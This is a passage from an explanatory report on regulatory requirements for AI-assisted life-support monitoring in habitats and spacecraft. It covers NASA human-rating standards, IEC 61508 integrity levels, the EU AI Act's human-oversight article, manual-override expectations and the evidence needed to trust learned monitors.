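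Anderson puts the margin of error at 17.6 percentage points. That figure is valid only for a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers, and people with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer. The survey is still useful evidence of what future users would accept, but it can't show whether a permanent override would make them safer, because nobody had to use one.

The respondents' wish for an override at all times also goes further than NASA's rule, which requires that crews can override high-level automation only when switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. In the hull-breach scenario, an override that let someone reopen a sealed hatch might be what the respondents want but not meet that condition.

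The respondents also wanted very high reliability, and in one scenario up to 92 per cent asked for AI that was at least 99 per cent free of errors. A monitor that makes one judgement an hour would still make about 88 errors a year at 99 per cent. A life-support requirement would have to specify how often the AI makes a judgement and which errors count.

An override is of little use to a crew that has lost its skill at manual control. Anderson cites a study at NASA's Johnson Space Center of how spaceflight affects people's ability to take over manually during a simulated lunar landing.

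### Which rules are binding?

NASA has quite detailed rules for its own missions. *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (NPR 8705.2C, 2017) states that compliance is mandatory. In December 2023, NASA moved the directive's technical requirements, unchanged, into a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29. NASA's list of directives shows that the agency extended the directive's expiry date from July 2022 to July 2024, so a project should check which version its contract cites. NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024) covers missions farther from Earth.

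The 2023 standard requires a crewed system to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event. Masks, fire extinguishers and pressure suits do not count towards this, because they limit the harm from an emergency without preventing it. Among the steps of retreat, a fallback controller could count. Going home early by ordinary means can also count, but escaping a catastrophe already under way cannot. The walls of a pressure vessel are exempt, since a spacecraft can't carry a spare hull, but designers must follow approved standards and safety margins for them.

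The system must also detect faults that affect critical equipment or crew health and alert people to them. It must be able to limit dangerous behaviour by critical software, including wrong outputs, because NASA accepts that it is hard to prove complex software is free of such behaviour. This comes close to requiring a fallback, but NASA leaves the method to the designers. The standard does not require displays to show the age of a reading or an "unknown" state.

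NASA-STD-3001 sets the companion requirements for health and human factors. It has long required spacecraft to display the main measurements of cabin air and to alert the crew when any of them is outside safe limits. NASA (2026) approved the latest revision of the standard's second volume on 14 July 2026, which changed the section on analysing trends in environmental data. The standard binds contractors only as far as their contracts specify.

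A private habitat with no NASA mission aboard therefore falls largely outside these rules. A 2024 US law extended, until 2028, a restriction that largely prevents regulators from setting new safety rules for people on commercial spacecraft. Industry has written voluntary standards. One of them, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Failure Tolerance for Occupant Safety of Suborbital Vehicles*, covers only brief flights and excludes malicious attacks on software. Submersibles have their own mix of rules, which the Titan mostly avoided.

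IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, is also voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. It sorts safety functions into four levels. For a rarely used function, such as an alarm, level 1 allows failure on at most 1 demand in 10, level 2 on 1 in 100, level 3 on 1 in 1,000 and level 4 on 1 in 10,000. The three-sensor vote with shared causes failed on about 0.12 per cent of occasions, or 1.2 in 1,000, so on that figure alone it would reach level 2 but narrowly miss level 3.

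The 2010 edition lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at level 2 and above, though a developer may argue for an exception. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that gives guidance on using AI in and around safety functions but sets no requirements. They have also been working on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements.

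Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stay aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to stop the system in a safe state. Life support has no safe resting state, so in a habitat the stop button would have to transfer control to the fallback controller.

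These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed uses, such as parts of critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Even then, Article 14 will probably not apply to most closed habitats. The Act does not list spacecraft or submersibles among its high-risk uses. Its product rules depend on other EU laws, and several of these exclude the relevant craft. The law on pressure equipment excludes ships and rockets, and the law on recreational boats excludes submersibles. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, which would include AI on a naval submarine. A designer can still follow Article 14 voluntarily, as a sensible list of questions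 to ask.

### Gaps for learned components

All these documents leave open how much evidence a learned monitor needs. Testing alone is unlikely to provide enough, because ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 faults without a miss, compared with about 300 for 1 in 100. It is more practical to prove by analysis that a simple monitor and fallback are reliable, and to let the learned part work only within the limits they enforce.

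Under IEC 61508, engineers analyse the effects of a software change to decide what to test again. They can often confine a change in conventional code to one module, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to any input. It is therefore safest to assume that no earlier test result still holds.

NASA's rules on human error also fit automation bias poorly. They define an error as an action that the person did not intend, or a failure to carry out a prescribed action correctly. A crew member who replaces a healthy oxygen valve because the display wrongly showed a fault intended to replace it, and may have followed the procedure correctly. The requirement to limit harm from wrong software outputs could cover this case, but only if the safety analysis treats a false status report as a hazard even when the software doesn't control any valves.
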